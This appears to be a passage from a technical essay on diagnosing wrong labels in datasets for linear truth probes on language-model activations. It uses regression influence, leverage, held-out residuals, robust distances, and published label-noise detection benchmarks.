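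The classes in a high-dimensional probe dataset usually don't overlap, but an L2 penalty limits the length of the weight vector for a similar reason. The best fit can't have a higher penalized loss than the zero-weight probe, so (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_d²) is at most N log 2, where N is the total number of rows. With 1,000 rows and λ = 10, the length can't exceed 11.8, whatever the outliers are.

The second theorem of Croux and colleagues shows that outliers can shrink the slope almost to zero. This takes at most two added rows per input, or 2(p − 1) in total, where p is the number of coefficients including the constant. The construction places two rows at the same very distant point along each input's axis, one labeled 1 and the other 0. If the decision boundary is far from even one of these points, one of the two rows there has an enormous loss. If the boundary passes close to all of them, the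 original rows are all far to one side of it, and those with the opposite label have enormous losses. With a slope near zero, the loss is only about log 2 per row.

For a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant, 2(p − 1) is 8,192, more than five times the number of rows in *cities*. But this is an upper limit on the number of outliers needed, and far fewer can do serious damage. Croux and colleagues showed this by adding a single test to the 39 in the finger data. They gave it the outcome "constriction" and the same value, s, for log volume and log rate, then varied s. Higher volume and rate both make constriction more likely, so at large positive values of s the added test was a good leverage point and barely changed the slopes. At large negative values it became a bad leverage point that pulled the slopes towards zero, and the share of tests classified correctly could fall close to the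 50 percent expected from guessing.

*A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) finds the same contrast when calculating the effect of a single distant point, and the influence formula explains it. If we double the activation vectors of the two distant rows in the table above and keep the weights and all other rows fixed, both logits rise from 3 to 6. For the row with the fitting label, (y − p̂)² falls much faster than the distance grows, so its influence drops from 0.013 to about 0.0001. For the row with the contradicting label, (y − p̂)² is already close to 1, so its influence rises with distance, from 5.4 to about 20.

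Croux and colleagues also simulated 1,000 samples of 100 rows and added 11 bad leverage points to each. The fitted coefficients became strongly biased, and the model classified fewer of the original rows correctly. Standard errors, the usual warning of an unstable fit, would not have helped, because they grow without limit when the weights do but not when the slope collapses to zero.

### A shrinking slope in a probe

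The most visible sign in a probe would be lower confidence on ordinary rows. If every weight shrank to a tenth of its size, a row's logit of 3.9 would become 0.39, and its fitted probability would fall from 0.98 to 0.60. Fitted probabilities across the dataset would cluster near 0.5. Accuracy and AUROC might not reveal this loss of confidence. In a probe without a constant, shrinking all the weights equally changes neither score, because every row stays on the same side of the boundary and in the same order.

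A few bad leverage points could shrink residuals elsewhere in the dataset enough to hide vertical outliers. The mislabeled Paris row's Pearson residual, for example, would go from −7.0 to −1.2, too small for any of the usual cut-offs.

A large λ also shrinks the weights. To find out whether λ or a few influential rows are responsible, a researcher can remove the few rows with the highest influence and refit with the same λ. If the weights grow substantially and the probabilities move towards 0 and 1, those rows were keeping the weights small. This comparison can fail if several bad leverage points have pulled the fit so close to them that none has a high influence value.

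The shrinkage would probably be uneven. Removing a row changes the weights along A⁻¹x, so a bad leverage point mainly affects the features that make its activation unusual. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) gives an example with one input related to the label, 999 unrelated inputs, and an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight. With 5 or 10 outliers added, the weight on the useful input soon became hard to distinguish from the weights on the useless ones. An L2 penalty may not behave the same way, but a probe with thousands of coordinates could likewise come to rely on features unrelated to truth. Its accuracy on held-out rows would then fall, even if its accuracy on the training rows stayed high.

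A complete collapse is less likely in a standardized probe, because standardization limits how far out a lone training row can be, while the outliers in the theorem can be arbitrarily far out.

### Dividing influence by leverage

If influence is the product of misfit and distance, dividing it by leverage should leave the misfit. Plummer (2026), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, credits Parsons and Bao (2022) with formalizing this idea and adapts it to a wide range of models. His outlier score is a row's share of the total influence divided by its share of the total leverage. A high score means the row affects the fit more than its inputs alone would suggest, so its outcome may be unusual.

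Plummer measures influence by how much the log probability of a row's outcome varies over the plausible values of the weights. In a linear regression with known noise variance σ², this works out as

(y − ŷ)²h/σ² + h²/2.

Dividing by h leaves (y − ŷ)²/σ² + h/2, the squared residual divided by the noise variance, plus half the leverage. The second term can't exceed 0.5, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the residual.

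The same is true of the Cook-type influence. Dividing it by h gives r²/(1 − h)², which for the four rows at logit 3 is:

| Kind of row | Influence divided by leverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary row | 0.05 |
| Vertical outlier | 20 |
| Good leverage point | 0.07 |
| Bad leverage point | 30 |

The ratio separates the two rows whose labels contradict the probe from the two whose labels fit it. It doesn't separate the vertical outlier from the bad leverage point, so the researcher still needs b. For single rows of a probe, the ratio adds little information beyond the residuals.

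The ratio's advantage over raw influence is clear in Plummer's analysis of 2,835 abalone, a kind of shellfish. The model predicts the weight of the meat from the animal's sex, size and total weight. One animal accounted for nearly half of the total influence, but its recorded height was 226 and its length only 91, so the height was almost certainly a data error. The ratio picked out a different animal, which had the least meat relative to its total weight but neither high leverage nor high influence. In a probe dataset, the first animal would correspond to a row with a faulty activation (x), and the second to a row with an unusual label (y).

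An unusual y value can still be correct. Plummer also modeled hourly bicycle rentals in Washington in 2011. The hour with the highest ratio began at midnight on May 2, just after President Obama announced the death of Osama bin Laden and crowds gathered in the city center. Another outlying hour followed an earthquake that disrupted public transport. The rental counts were accurate, but the model had no input describing either event.

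### Inspecting the most influential rows

In the largest test of influence on real labels, *Influence Sketching*, Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) fitted logistic regressions to 2.3 million Windows program files, each described by 98,450 features. An automatic system had labeled the files "clean" or "malicious" by looking for known malware signatures, so it rarely labeled clean files malicious but often missed new malware. To make leverage feasible to compute, they first compressed the features to 5,000 random combinations. Their score was r²h/(1 − h), which differs from the Cook-type influence only by a factor of 1 − h.

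Wojnowicz and colleagues had separate ratings of the software's publisher for some of the clean-labeled files, and used them as a rough guide to whether the label could be trusted.

| Influence among the rated files | Share from highly trusted publishers |
|---|---|
| Top 0.1 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Next 0.1 percent | 21.1 percent |
| All others | 31.3 percent |

Influence distinguished trusted from untrusted labels better than squared Pearson residuals did. Wojnowicz and colleagues suggest this is because the labeling system was more likely to fail on unusual files. If so, the advantage depends on how the errors arose. In a dataset like *cities*, where clerical errors are as likely on ordinary statements as on unusual ones, an atypical activation would add no evidence that its label is wrong.

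Nevertheless, the model's prediction matched the label for 99.4 percent of the 23,000 files with the highest influence scores, about 1 percent of the training set. When Wojnowicz and colleagues removed the top 230,000 files and refitted a model with an L1 penalty, its accuracy on test files fell from 99.47 to 90.24 percent. Removing the same number at random reduced it only to 99.45 percent. The test labels came from the same imperfect system as the training labels, so errors shared by both could explain some of the drop. But a loss of nine percentage points suggests that many of the deleted files contained information needed for accurate predictions.

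The scores were more useful for choosing which disagreements to examine. In the top 23,000, the model classified 133 clean-labeled files as malicious. Wojnowicz and colleagues inspected the ten most influential of these and judged eight to be suspect or malicious. One was a video editor infected with a worm that four commercial virus scanners had missed. Others, such as a program for monitoring employees and a pirated copy of a database tool, were mislabeled only under some definitions of malware. Ten files is a small sample, and the researchers did not inspect a comparison group of less influential disagreements.

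The remaining two of the ten, an installer for encryption software and a printer driver, were legitimate and correctly labeled. The driver made a combination of system calls that sometimes occurs in malware. Wojnowicz and colleagues suggest using correctly labeled files like these to find new features that would help the model recognize similar software.

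## Computing both measures when activations have more dimensions than there are prompts

Pregibon worked with far more rows than inputs, whereas a probe on *cities* can have 4,096 weights and only 1,496 rows. Without a penalty, such a probe can fit every label, right or wrong, so all residuals shrink towards zero and every row has the same leverage. A penalty makes both measures computable, but the training residuals of wrong labels usually stay small because each label still strongly affects its own prediction.

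### Almost any labeling is separable

A labeling is *separable* if some set of weights puts all the 1s on one side of the boundary and all the 0s on the other. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the separable labelings of n rows with d coordinates. For a probe without a constant, the number is

2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines his argument, which adds one row at a time. If a boundary that fits the existing labels can pass exactly through the new row, a slight tilt either way gives that row either label. Otherwise the existing labels determine which side it falls on.

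With two coordinates, all 4 labelings of two rows are separable, as are 6 of the 8 labelings of three rows and 8 of the 16 labelings of four rows. In general, every labeling is separable when there are no more rows than coordinates, and exactly half of the labelings are separable when there are twice as many rows as coordinates. In high dimensions, the separable fraction falls steeply around that second point. With 4,096 coordinates, practically every labeling of 7,800 rows is separable, but fewer than 1 in 100,000 labelings of 8,600 rows are.

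Cover's limit of two rows per dimension applies to random labels with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out the limit for other labels when the inputs follow a normal distribution. If 90 percent of the labels are 1, the limit rises to about 3.9 rows per dimension. It also rises, without bound, as the labels depend more strongly on the inputs. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of input distributions and to other models of 0/1 outcomes. Truth labels depend on activations, so a truth dataset with 10,000 rows could still be separable in 4,096 dimensions, even with a few wrong labels.

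The count also assumes *general position*, meaning that every set of d or fewer rows is linearly independent. Two identical activations break this assumption, and no probe can separate them if their labels differ. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. If all activations lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the limit for random labels would be 100 rows, however many coordinates the model had. Real activations probably vary at least slightly in most directions, so a probe can still separate them by putting very large weights on the directions with little variation, though an L2 penalty discourages such weights.

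### Why the textbook diagnostics fail

An unpenalized probe has no finite best fit to separable labels, so the software stops at an iteration limit, and the residuals depend on when it stops. If the weights grow tenfold, a row with a logit of 1 towards its recorded label moves to a logit of 10, and its Pearson residual falls from 0.61 to 0.007, even if that label is wrong.

A very small penalty hardly helps. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, when the classes are separable and there are fewer rows than coordinates, the probe approaches the *maximum-margin* direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. This direction puts every row on the side of the boundary that matches its recorded label, even if the label is wrong, and keeps the nearest rows as far from the boundary as possible.

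Leverage also fails to distinguish between prompts. An unpenalized linear regression with at least as many independent coordinates as rows fits every outcome exactly, so every residual r is 0 and every leverage h is 1. The standardized residual r/√(1 − h) is then zero divided by zero.

With a moderate penalty the fit is finite, and its weights show how much each label contributes. At the best fit, λw = X′(y − p̂), so the logit of row i is

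η_i = (1/λ) Σ_j x_i′x_j (y_j − p̂_j).

Row i's own term in this sum is its squared length times its raw residual, divided by λ. After standardization, the squared length averages 4,096. With λ = 10, a row with that squared length therefore adds about 410 times its raw residual to its own logit.

Suppose the other rows' terms are fixed and add up to 4, −4 or 0, where a positive number favors the recorded label. Solving for the logit gives:

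| Row | Logit from the other rows | Training logit | Training residual | Held-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 4 | 5.6 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Wrong label | −4 | 3.9 | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| Activation unrelated to the others | 0 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

The residuals are absolute Pearson residuals. The probe trained on all the rows gives the wrong label a probability of 0.98, although a probe fitted without that row would give it 0.02. The wrong label still has the largest training residual of the three, but no usual cut-off would flag it, and modest differences in vector length could reverse the order. The held-out residual, computed from a probe fitted without the row, separates the cases clearly. It is close to 1 for the unrelated row because the other rows carry no information about its label.

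### Masking and false flagging

The wrong label in the table is hard to detect because it pulls the fit toward itself, which is the simplest form of masking. Outliers can also mask one another. *Outliagnostics* (2019) describes a second outlier that becomes visible only after the first is removed. The same paper defines the converse, *swamping*, in which an ordinary row looks like an outlier only while a real outlier remains in the data. In a label check, swamping flags correctly labeled prompts. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026) attributes both effects in linear regression to outliers that attract the fitted line.

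Leaving out one row at a time doesn't reveal a group of rows that share the same error. Suppose *cities* contained twenty copies of the Icelandic sentence about Paris, all mislabeled 0, with the same length and penalty as above. Suppose also that their activations were unrelated to those of the other rows. Each copy would have a training logit of 7.06 towards the wrong label. If we removed one copy and refitted the probe, that copy's logit would fall only to 7.01, because the probe would still be trained on the other nineteen. Removing all twenty would reduce it to 0.

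*A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) describes the same problem in linear regression, where each outlier in a distant group may have small leverage and a residual near zero. All twenty Icelandic rows would then look ordinary on both measures.

The same kind of error can cause correctly labeled prompts to be flagged. Suppose a dataset has twenty negated statements, and a script that ignored the word "not" mislabeled fifteen of them. A probe could learn the inverted pattern from those fifteen, and the five correctly labeled statements would then have the large residuals.

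Statisticians have built procedures for detecting groups of outliers in high-dimensional linear regression. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, delete rows in groups and compute two statistics, one suited to overcoming masking and the other swamping. *An algorithm-based multiple detection influence measure for high dimensional regression using expectile* (2021) describes a procedure that runs a cautious test that flags few good rows, then an aggressive test that finds hidden outliers, and finally checks the flagged rows one at a time.

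A rough equivalent for a probe is to set the most extreme rows aside, refit, and score every row again, including those set aside. This can expose hidden errors and clear falsely flagged rows, but it would make the negation example worse. With the five correct statements set aside, the probe would learn about negation only from the fifteen wrong ones.

Leaving out all twenty negated statements together keeps them from influencing one another's predictions. Those predictions then come only from affirmative statements, which may be a poor guide to negated ones. Large residuals across the whole group would therefore be a reason to read several of the statements, but they wouldn't show which labels are wrong.

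### A held-out logit from a single fit

Refitting the probe without each row would take 1,496 fits for *cities*. The influence formula avoids this by approximating the removal of a row with one step of *Newton's method*, the usual fitting procedure, and the same step gives a held-out logit. With A = X′WX + λI, the weights change by

Δw = −A⁻¹x(y − p̂)/(1 − h).

Multiplying by x′ gives the change in the row's own logit. Since x′A⁻¹x = b, the held-out logit is approximately

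η − b(y − p̂)/(1 − h).

*A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out* (Rahnama Rad and Maleki, 2018) gives this formula for a wide range of models and penalties. In unpenalized linear regression the formula is exact, and the held-out residual equals the training residual divided by 1 − h.

Suppose a mislabeled row has a recorded label of 1, a training logit of 1 and a design distance of 4. Then:

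- p̂ = 0.731, so y − p̂ = 0.269 and p̂(1 − p̂) = 0.197.
- h = 0.197 × 4 = 0.786, so 1 − h = 0.214.
- The held-out logit is 1 − 4 × 0.269/0.214 = −4.04.

The Pearson residual is e^(−0.5) = 0.61 in training and e^(2.02) = 7.5 when the row is held out. Dividing the training residual by √(1 − h), the textbook correction, would give only 1.3. If the row's design distance were 0.4 instead, its training residual would still be 0.61 but its held-out residual would be 0.64, so training residuals alone can't distinguish the two cases.

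A held-out residual needs no further division by √(1 − h), because the row's label was not used in the fit. But it is noisier for a row far from the others. For linear regression, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) expresses it as the row's own error plus an estimation error that grows with this distance. With h = 0.786, the residual's standard deviation is 2.2 times that of the noise. A large held-out residual is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong label when b is also large. In the worked example, the calculation would be identical if the label of 1 were correct and a fit to the other rows predicted labels poorly for this kind of text.

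### When the one-step formula fails

Rahnama Rad and Maleki prove that the formula's largest error over all rows shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, when rows and coordinates increase together. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and enough curvature in the penalized loss. In their experiments, the approximation was good over a wide range of penalties but got worse at extremely small ones, especially with more coordinates than rows. The formula also assumes that the software has reached the minimum, so it is unreliable if the software stops early.

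Leaving out one row of a pair can also make a correct label look wrong. Suppose the honest and deceptive versions of a prompt are both correctly labeled, and their activation vectors each have a squared length of 4,096, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Suppose also that λ is 10 and neither vector is related to any other row. With both versions in training, each has a logit of 2.7 towards its own label. If we leave out one and refit, the remaining row pulls the omitted row's prediction towards the opposite label because their activations are similar. The omitted row's logit falls to −4.05, and its held-out residual of 7.6 falsely flags it as mislabeled. The one-step formula gives a logit of −3.2 and a residual of 5.0, so it underestimates the change but still flags the row.

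Leaving out both versions gives a logit of 0 and a residual of 1. The one-step method extends to such groups. Let B be the table of values x_i′A⁻¹x_j for the rows in the group, V the diagonal matrix of their values of p̂(1 − p̂), and r the list of their raw residuals. The held-out logits are approximately

η_group − B(I − VB)⁻¹r,

which is exact in this example. Token-by-token rows need the same treatment for the opposite reason, because leaving out one token while keeping the others from its prompt would mask a wrong label.

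A different approximation estimates the change in a row's loss directly, as r²h/(1 − h), where r is the Pearson residual. This formula treats the loss as a straight line, so it underestimates large changes. In linear regression at h = 0.9, the corresponding formula gives only 18 percent of the true change. For the mislabeled row in the worked example, the straight-line estimate is 1.4, but computing the loss at the held-out logit gives a change of 3.7.

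Dorseuil and colleagues tested how well the straight-line estimate finds the training examples most exposed to *membership inference*, an attack that determines whether an example was in the training data. They compared its ranking with one based on 200 retrained models. For a linear probe on an image model, the top 5 percent by this estimate included 90 percent of the most exposed 1 percent, while the top 5 percent by training loss included 74 percent. For a linear probe on the language model BERT, the figures were 8 and 11 percent, little better than the 5 percent expected by chance. They suspect that the BERT probe had learned very little. The test concerns privacy, not label errors, but it is a reason to check one-step estimates against some actual refits.

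### Leverage with the penalty included

A penalized design distance doesn't require a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. With K = XX′, the table of products between rows, the values of b are the diagonal of

(1/λ)[K − KW^½(λI + W^½KW^½)⁻¹W^½K].

The matrix to invert has one row and column per prompt. For *cities*, forming and inverting it takes about 13 billion operations, compared with about 94 billion for the direct route, based on Rahnama Rad and Maleki's operation counts. A laptop can do either in seconds. Avoiding refitting saves much more time. In their neuroscience example with 3,133 rows and 10,000 coordinates, the approximation took 7 seconds, while leaving out each row in turn took almost 17 hours. That model used an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero and makes the approximation faster.

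Including a row in the training data also reduces that row's design distance. Without the row, the distance is b/(1 − h), which raises the worked example's value from 4 to 18.7. This version is better for ranking rows by isolation, although it still depends on the other rows' fitted probabilities.

### Robust distances need fewer dimensions

The robust Mahalanobis distance, which catches groups like the twenty Icelandic copies, needs a different approach. Its usual form, the *minimum covariance determinant*, searches for the half of the rows whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, a measure of the volume those rows occupy. Half of *cities* is 748 rows, which can vary in at most 747 directions. In 4,096 dimensions, every half therefore has a determinant of zero, so the search can't find the most compact one. The covariance matrix also has no inverse, which the distance formula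 requires.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) solves this by replacing the coordinates with a smaller number of *components*, the perpendicular directions in which the rows vary most. Outliers can pull ordinary PCA's components toward them, so Centofanti and colleagues begin with a robust version. They then apply the minimum covariance determinant to the reduced data, because a row can fit the main directions well and still lie far out along them. They separately estimate the variation outside those directions. A probe dataset also needs both checks, because a row that is unusual only in a discarded direction looks ordinary after the reduction.

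Their PCA also limits the effect of individual extreme entries. Methods that downweight whole rows need at least half of the rows to be clean, and a small share of bad entries scattered across the data can leave too few clean rows. With 102 columns and 1 percent of entries bad at random, 64 percent of rows contain at least one bad entry. With 4,096 coordinates, one bad entry in 10,000 would affect about a third of the rows.

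Centofanti and colleagues designed their full method for linear regression with at least as many inputs as rows, but not far more. Only the distance calculations can be used for a probe, and they might work poorly with a few hundred prompts.

### Does the number of components decide the ranking?

A weakness of this approach is that the choice of k, the number of components, often determines which rows look unusual by linear leverage. Each component adds to a row's leverage the square of the row's standardized score on that component, divided by n − 1. Suppose there are 1,000 rows. Row A is ten standard deviations from the mean on component 3, row B is equally far out on component 150, and both have typical scores on all other components.

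| Components kept | Leverage of A, relative to the average | Leverage of B, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 999 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Row B looks ordinary until we include component 150. Row A is easy to spot with 10 components but hard to spot with 500, because hundreds of ordinary scores dilute the extreme one. With 999 components and a constant, every row has a leverage of 1.

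The share of variance explained isn't enough to choose k, because a 90 percent threshold could retain two components in a model with very large activations and several hundred in another.

Penalized leverage replaces the sharp cut with a gradual one by giving less weight to directions with less spread relative to λ. The result still depends on λ, but prediction on held-out rows gives an independent reason to prefer a particular value, and nothing comparable determines k.

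Leverage can still miss an unusual prompt. The λ that predicts best may give little weight to a direction in which only one rare format differs. A row in that format then has little influence on this probe, so its low leverage is accurate, but the text may still be the only one of its kind. Computing the distance at several values of k, such as 10, 50 and 200, shows whether a row is extreme at all of them or only at some. If a row stands out only at 200, the component responsible may show which other rows share its peculiarity.

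The reduction should apply only to the distances. PCA ranks directions by variance, regardless of the labels, and the direction that separates true from false statements may have little variance. The first 50 components could leave it out, and a probe fitted to them would then give large residuals to many correctly labeled rows.

### A procedure for a real dataset

The computing requirements below are for *cities*, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. Because an L2-penalized probe's weights are a linear combination of the training rows, rotating the data into at most 1,496 coordinates leaves every fitted probability unchanged. A fit in those coordinates should take around a second on a laptop.

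1. Save the activations at several layers and give every row a group number. Rows that share a fact, a city or a prompt belong to the same group, so *cities* has 748 groups. Running the language model is usually the most expensive part, but one pass covers all the layers, and each layer takes only about 25 megabytes to store.
2. Divide the groups into ten *folds*, or equal parts, and fit the probe ten times, leaving out a different fold each time. Do this for about ten values of λ and choose the one with the lowest log loss on the omitted rows. This takes 100 fits. Log loss is a better criterion than accuracy because residuals depend on the probabilities.
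3. With that λ, repeat the ten fits for five random divisions of the groups, which takes 50 more fits. Average each row's five held-out logits and compute its residual from the average.
4. Fit the probe once to all the rows, then compute b, h and the one-step held-out logits for each group. This costs one fit and one matrix inversion. If a group's one-step logits differ greatly from those in step 3, refit without that group.
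5. Compute robust distances after reducing the activations to 10, 50 and 200 components, along with the distance of each row from the retained directions. The reduction itself is cheap, while the search for the most compact half may take a few minutes.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at two other layers, which brings the total to 453 fits.

Standardizing the activations can greatly change the appropriate λ. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the average variance per coordinate within each class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A penalty that is strong for raw Llama activations would have almost no effect on raw Gemma ones. Steps 2 and 3 should compute the means and standard deviations from the training folds only.

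Ten folds are a compromise between accuracy and computing time. Rahnama Rad and Maleki show that leaving out large folds exaggerates prediction error in high dimensions, because the probe loses too much training data. In their example, with 250 rows and 1,000 coordinates, the bias fell as the number of folds rose from three to five to ten. For a dataset as small as *cities*, it is also practical to refit the probe without each of the 748 groups in turn, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour per layer. The one-step formula is more useful for token-by-token datasets, which can have tens of thousands of rows.

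If the dataset mixes several templates, it's worth repeating step 3 with each template's rows together in one fold. This would reveal when a whole template's labels are inconsistent with the rest of the data, as in the example of the twenty negated statements.

The random seeds in step 3 change only the division into folds, since an L2-penalized logistic regression has a single best fit. If a row's residual is large in one division but small in the other four, it probably depends on a few particular rows, which the refits can identify. Changing the layer changes the activations themselves, so a row that is distant at only one layer may have a massive activation there or an extraction mistake. A wrong label should produce a large held-out residual at every layer where the probe works well. Agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because each layer adds its output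 to the same residual stream, and a shortcut that misleads the probe at one layer is likely to be available at the next.

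## How well wrong labels and rare valid examples have been told apart in tests

Held-out residuals and distances can't fully sort a dataset, because some wrong labels have small residuals and some rare valid examples have large ones. Researchers have tested similar scores by planting known errors in clean datasets and checking which examples each score picks out. Most of these experiments used neural image classifiers, so only some of the results apply to probes.

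### Mislabeled, atypical, out of distribution and hard

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) defines three kinds of problem example. A *mislabeled* example has an ordinary input and a wrong label. An *atypical* example has a valid label and an input that the dataset's source rarely produces, such as an object seen from an unusual angle. An *out-of-distribution* example has an input that the source would never produce, such as a photo of a dog among handwritten digits.

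Seedat and colleagues call all three kinds *hard*. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, use the word only for correctly labeled examples that a model has trouble learning. Such an example can be hard because its class is rare, members of its class vary a lot, or it lies close to the decision boundary.

| Kind of row | Usual distance | Usual held-out residual | Exception |
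|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | ordinary | large | Many similar rows have the same error, so the probe learns it. |
| Atypical | large | small | The training data contain no similar row, so the probe guesses or is confidently wrong. |
| Out of distribution | large | unpredictable | The input is only slightly altered, so its distance is ordinary. |
| Hard because it is near the boundary | ordinary | about 1 | An overconfident probe gives it a probability near 0 or 1. |

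The exception for atypical rows causes the most trouble. If a probe trained only on affirmative statements gave the correctly labeled Japan statement a 0.05 probability of being true, the held-out Pearson residual would be 4.4, the same size as for an ordinary row labeled false with a fitted probability of 0.95. If the Icelandic sentence's activation were unrelated to the others, its residual would be only about 1.

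Whether a row is atypical or out of distribution depends on what the dataset is meant to cover, so distance can't separate the two. The Icelandic sentence is out of distribution if *cities* is meant to cover only its English template, but atypical if the probe should work on factual statements in any language.

### Margins and deliberately wrong labels

In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) score each training image by its *area under the margin* (AUM), which is its average margin over all passes through the data. The *margin* is the network's logit for the image's recorded label minus its highest logit for any other label. If a photo of a bird is labeled "dog," training on it pushes the network towards "dog," while training on correctly labeled birds pushes the network towards "bird." The photo's margin therefore tends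 to stay negative until the network memorizes the photo.

An AUM of zero is a poor cut-off for finding wrong labels. In a version of CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) with 40 percent wrong labels, up to 40 percent of the correctly labeled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore moved a random sample of images into an invented extra class. The network can learn these *threshold samples* only by memorizing them, so they behave like known errors. They counted any other image as mislabeled if its AUM was at or below the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs.

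In tests with random wrong labels, when errors were common, at least 90 percent of the images the method flagged were mislabeled (precision), and it flagged at least 90 percent of the mislabeled images (recall). It did worse when errors were rare and there were 100 or 200 classes. This is a concern for probe datasets, where perhaps 1 percent of labels are wrong.

Pleiss and colleagues did not deliberately add any rare valid images, so their evidence that the method keeps such images is indirect. It comes from the error rate of networks retrained without the flagged images. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, with 40 percent of the labels wrong, removing the flagged images reduced test error from 43.3 to 12.5 percent. A network trained on only the correctly labeled images had an error of 9.7 percent, so the method can't have removed much that mattered for the average test image. But rare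 kinds of image make up so little of the test set that doing worse on them would barely change the average error.

### Forgetting after training on new data

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, trained a network on half of a dataset until it fitted every label, then continued training on only the other half. For each example in the first half, they recorded when the network permanently stopped predicting the label given in the dataset. The network should stop predicting a wrong label quickly, because the second half contains many similar examples with the correct label.

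They gave random wrong labels to 10 percent of the examples in both halves. On CIFAR-10, forgetting time detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.740 for how late the network learned each example. But simpler measures from the first round of training were sometimes better. Average confidence in the recorded label scored 0.947 on CIFAR-10, and average accuracy scored 0.899 on CIFAR-100, where forgetting time scored 0.865.

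Forgetting time had a clearer advantage in a test with rare examples. Maini and colleagues merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, each made up of five subgroups with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network learned images from small subgroups later, so they would be hard to tell from mislabeled images by learning time. Forgetting time was barely related to subgroup size.

However, even the smallest subgroup had about 16 images in each half, so the second round of training included similar images that helped the network retain what it had learned about that subgroup. A lone Icelandic statement would have no similar examples to help in this way. A simulated dataset in the same paper is closer to that case because its rare groups had only a few examples in total. There, the network forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly.

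The method confused wrong labels with correct labels that contradict a shortcut. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes, it quickly forgot airplanes on green backgrounds and horses against the sky, apparently because it relied on the background. In a truth dataset, rows in which the true answer differs from the obedient one would be at similar risk of being mistaken for mislabeled rows.

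Maini and colleagues also tested the method on text. They trained the language model BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They list ten sentences that BERT forgot by its third pass through the second half of the data, and judge all ten to be mislabeled. One was "Lacks depth," labeled "positive." These errors were already in the data rather than planted, but we can't tell from ten sentences how many errors the method missed.

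### When rare classes look mislabeled

Forouzesh and Thiran ran the most direct test of the distinction by planting wrong labels and hard examples in the same data. They made three versions of a 200-class photo collection. In the first, the rarest classes had a sixteenth as many images as the most common. In the second, some classes were less varied because they contained many altered copies of a few photos. For the third, they altered images to bring them closer to a decision boundary without crossing it. They then assigned random labels to between 0 and 40 percent of the images in each class, so that about 20 percent of all labels were wrong.

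For each method, the table gives the percentage of wrong labels it removed, followed by the percentage of the hardest correctly labeled images it kept.

| Method | Rare classes | Varied classes | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the half with the highest loss | 69 / 3 | 73 / 38 | 82 / 46 |
| Remove the half with the lowest AUM | 86 / 0.1 | 90 / 37 | 99 / 51 |
| Total loss during training, with a fitted cut-off | 52 / 12 | 63 / 69 | 97 / 70 |
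| Accuracy during training combined with distance | 46 / 61 | 43 / 68 | 68 / 77 |

When some classes were rare, AUM caught most of the wrong labels but discarded 99.9 percent of the hardest valid images. This comparison puts AUM at a disadvantage, because Forouzesh and Thiran removed half of the dataset instead of using the cut-off from threshold samples. Even so, nearly every image from the rarest classes fell in the half that AUM scored as more likely to be mislabeled.

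The last row of the table is Forouzesh and Thiran's own method, which is the closest of the four to combining residual with leverage. It uses the distance between an image's internal representation in the network and the average representation of all images with the same recorded label, measured when the network first classifies half of its training images correctly. This distance increased with label noise but not with hardness. They combined it with accuracy during training and sorted the images into three groups. Sorting them into only two had mixed many hard images with mislabeled ones.

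The method never discarded most of the hard images, but it left more than half of the wrong labels in two of the three versions. For varied classes, total loss removed more wrong labels and kept more hard images. Near the boundary, it caught far more wrong labels but kept slightly fewer hard images. Adding a distance therefore helped most when images were hard because they were rare.

### Thirteen scores and eight kinds of hard example

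Seedat and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 13 scores on eight kinds of planted example in more than 14,000 setups. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photos and data tables. Some wrong labels were random, and others were plausible confusions, such as labeling a 1 as a 7. They created atypical images by magnifying an image or shifting it so that part was cut off. They created out-of-distribution images by adding noise, changing the texture, or substituting pictures from an unrelated dataset.

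Scores based on the network's confidence or margin during training did best overall. Random wrong labels and unrelated images were much easier to find than plausible wrong labels and atypical images. Scores based on distance generally suited altered inputs better than wrong labels, but distance from the average of the labeled class was very good at finding plausible wrong labels.

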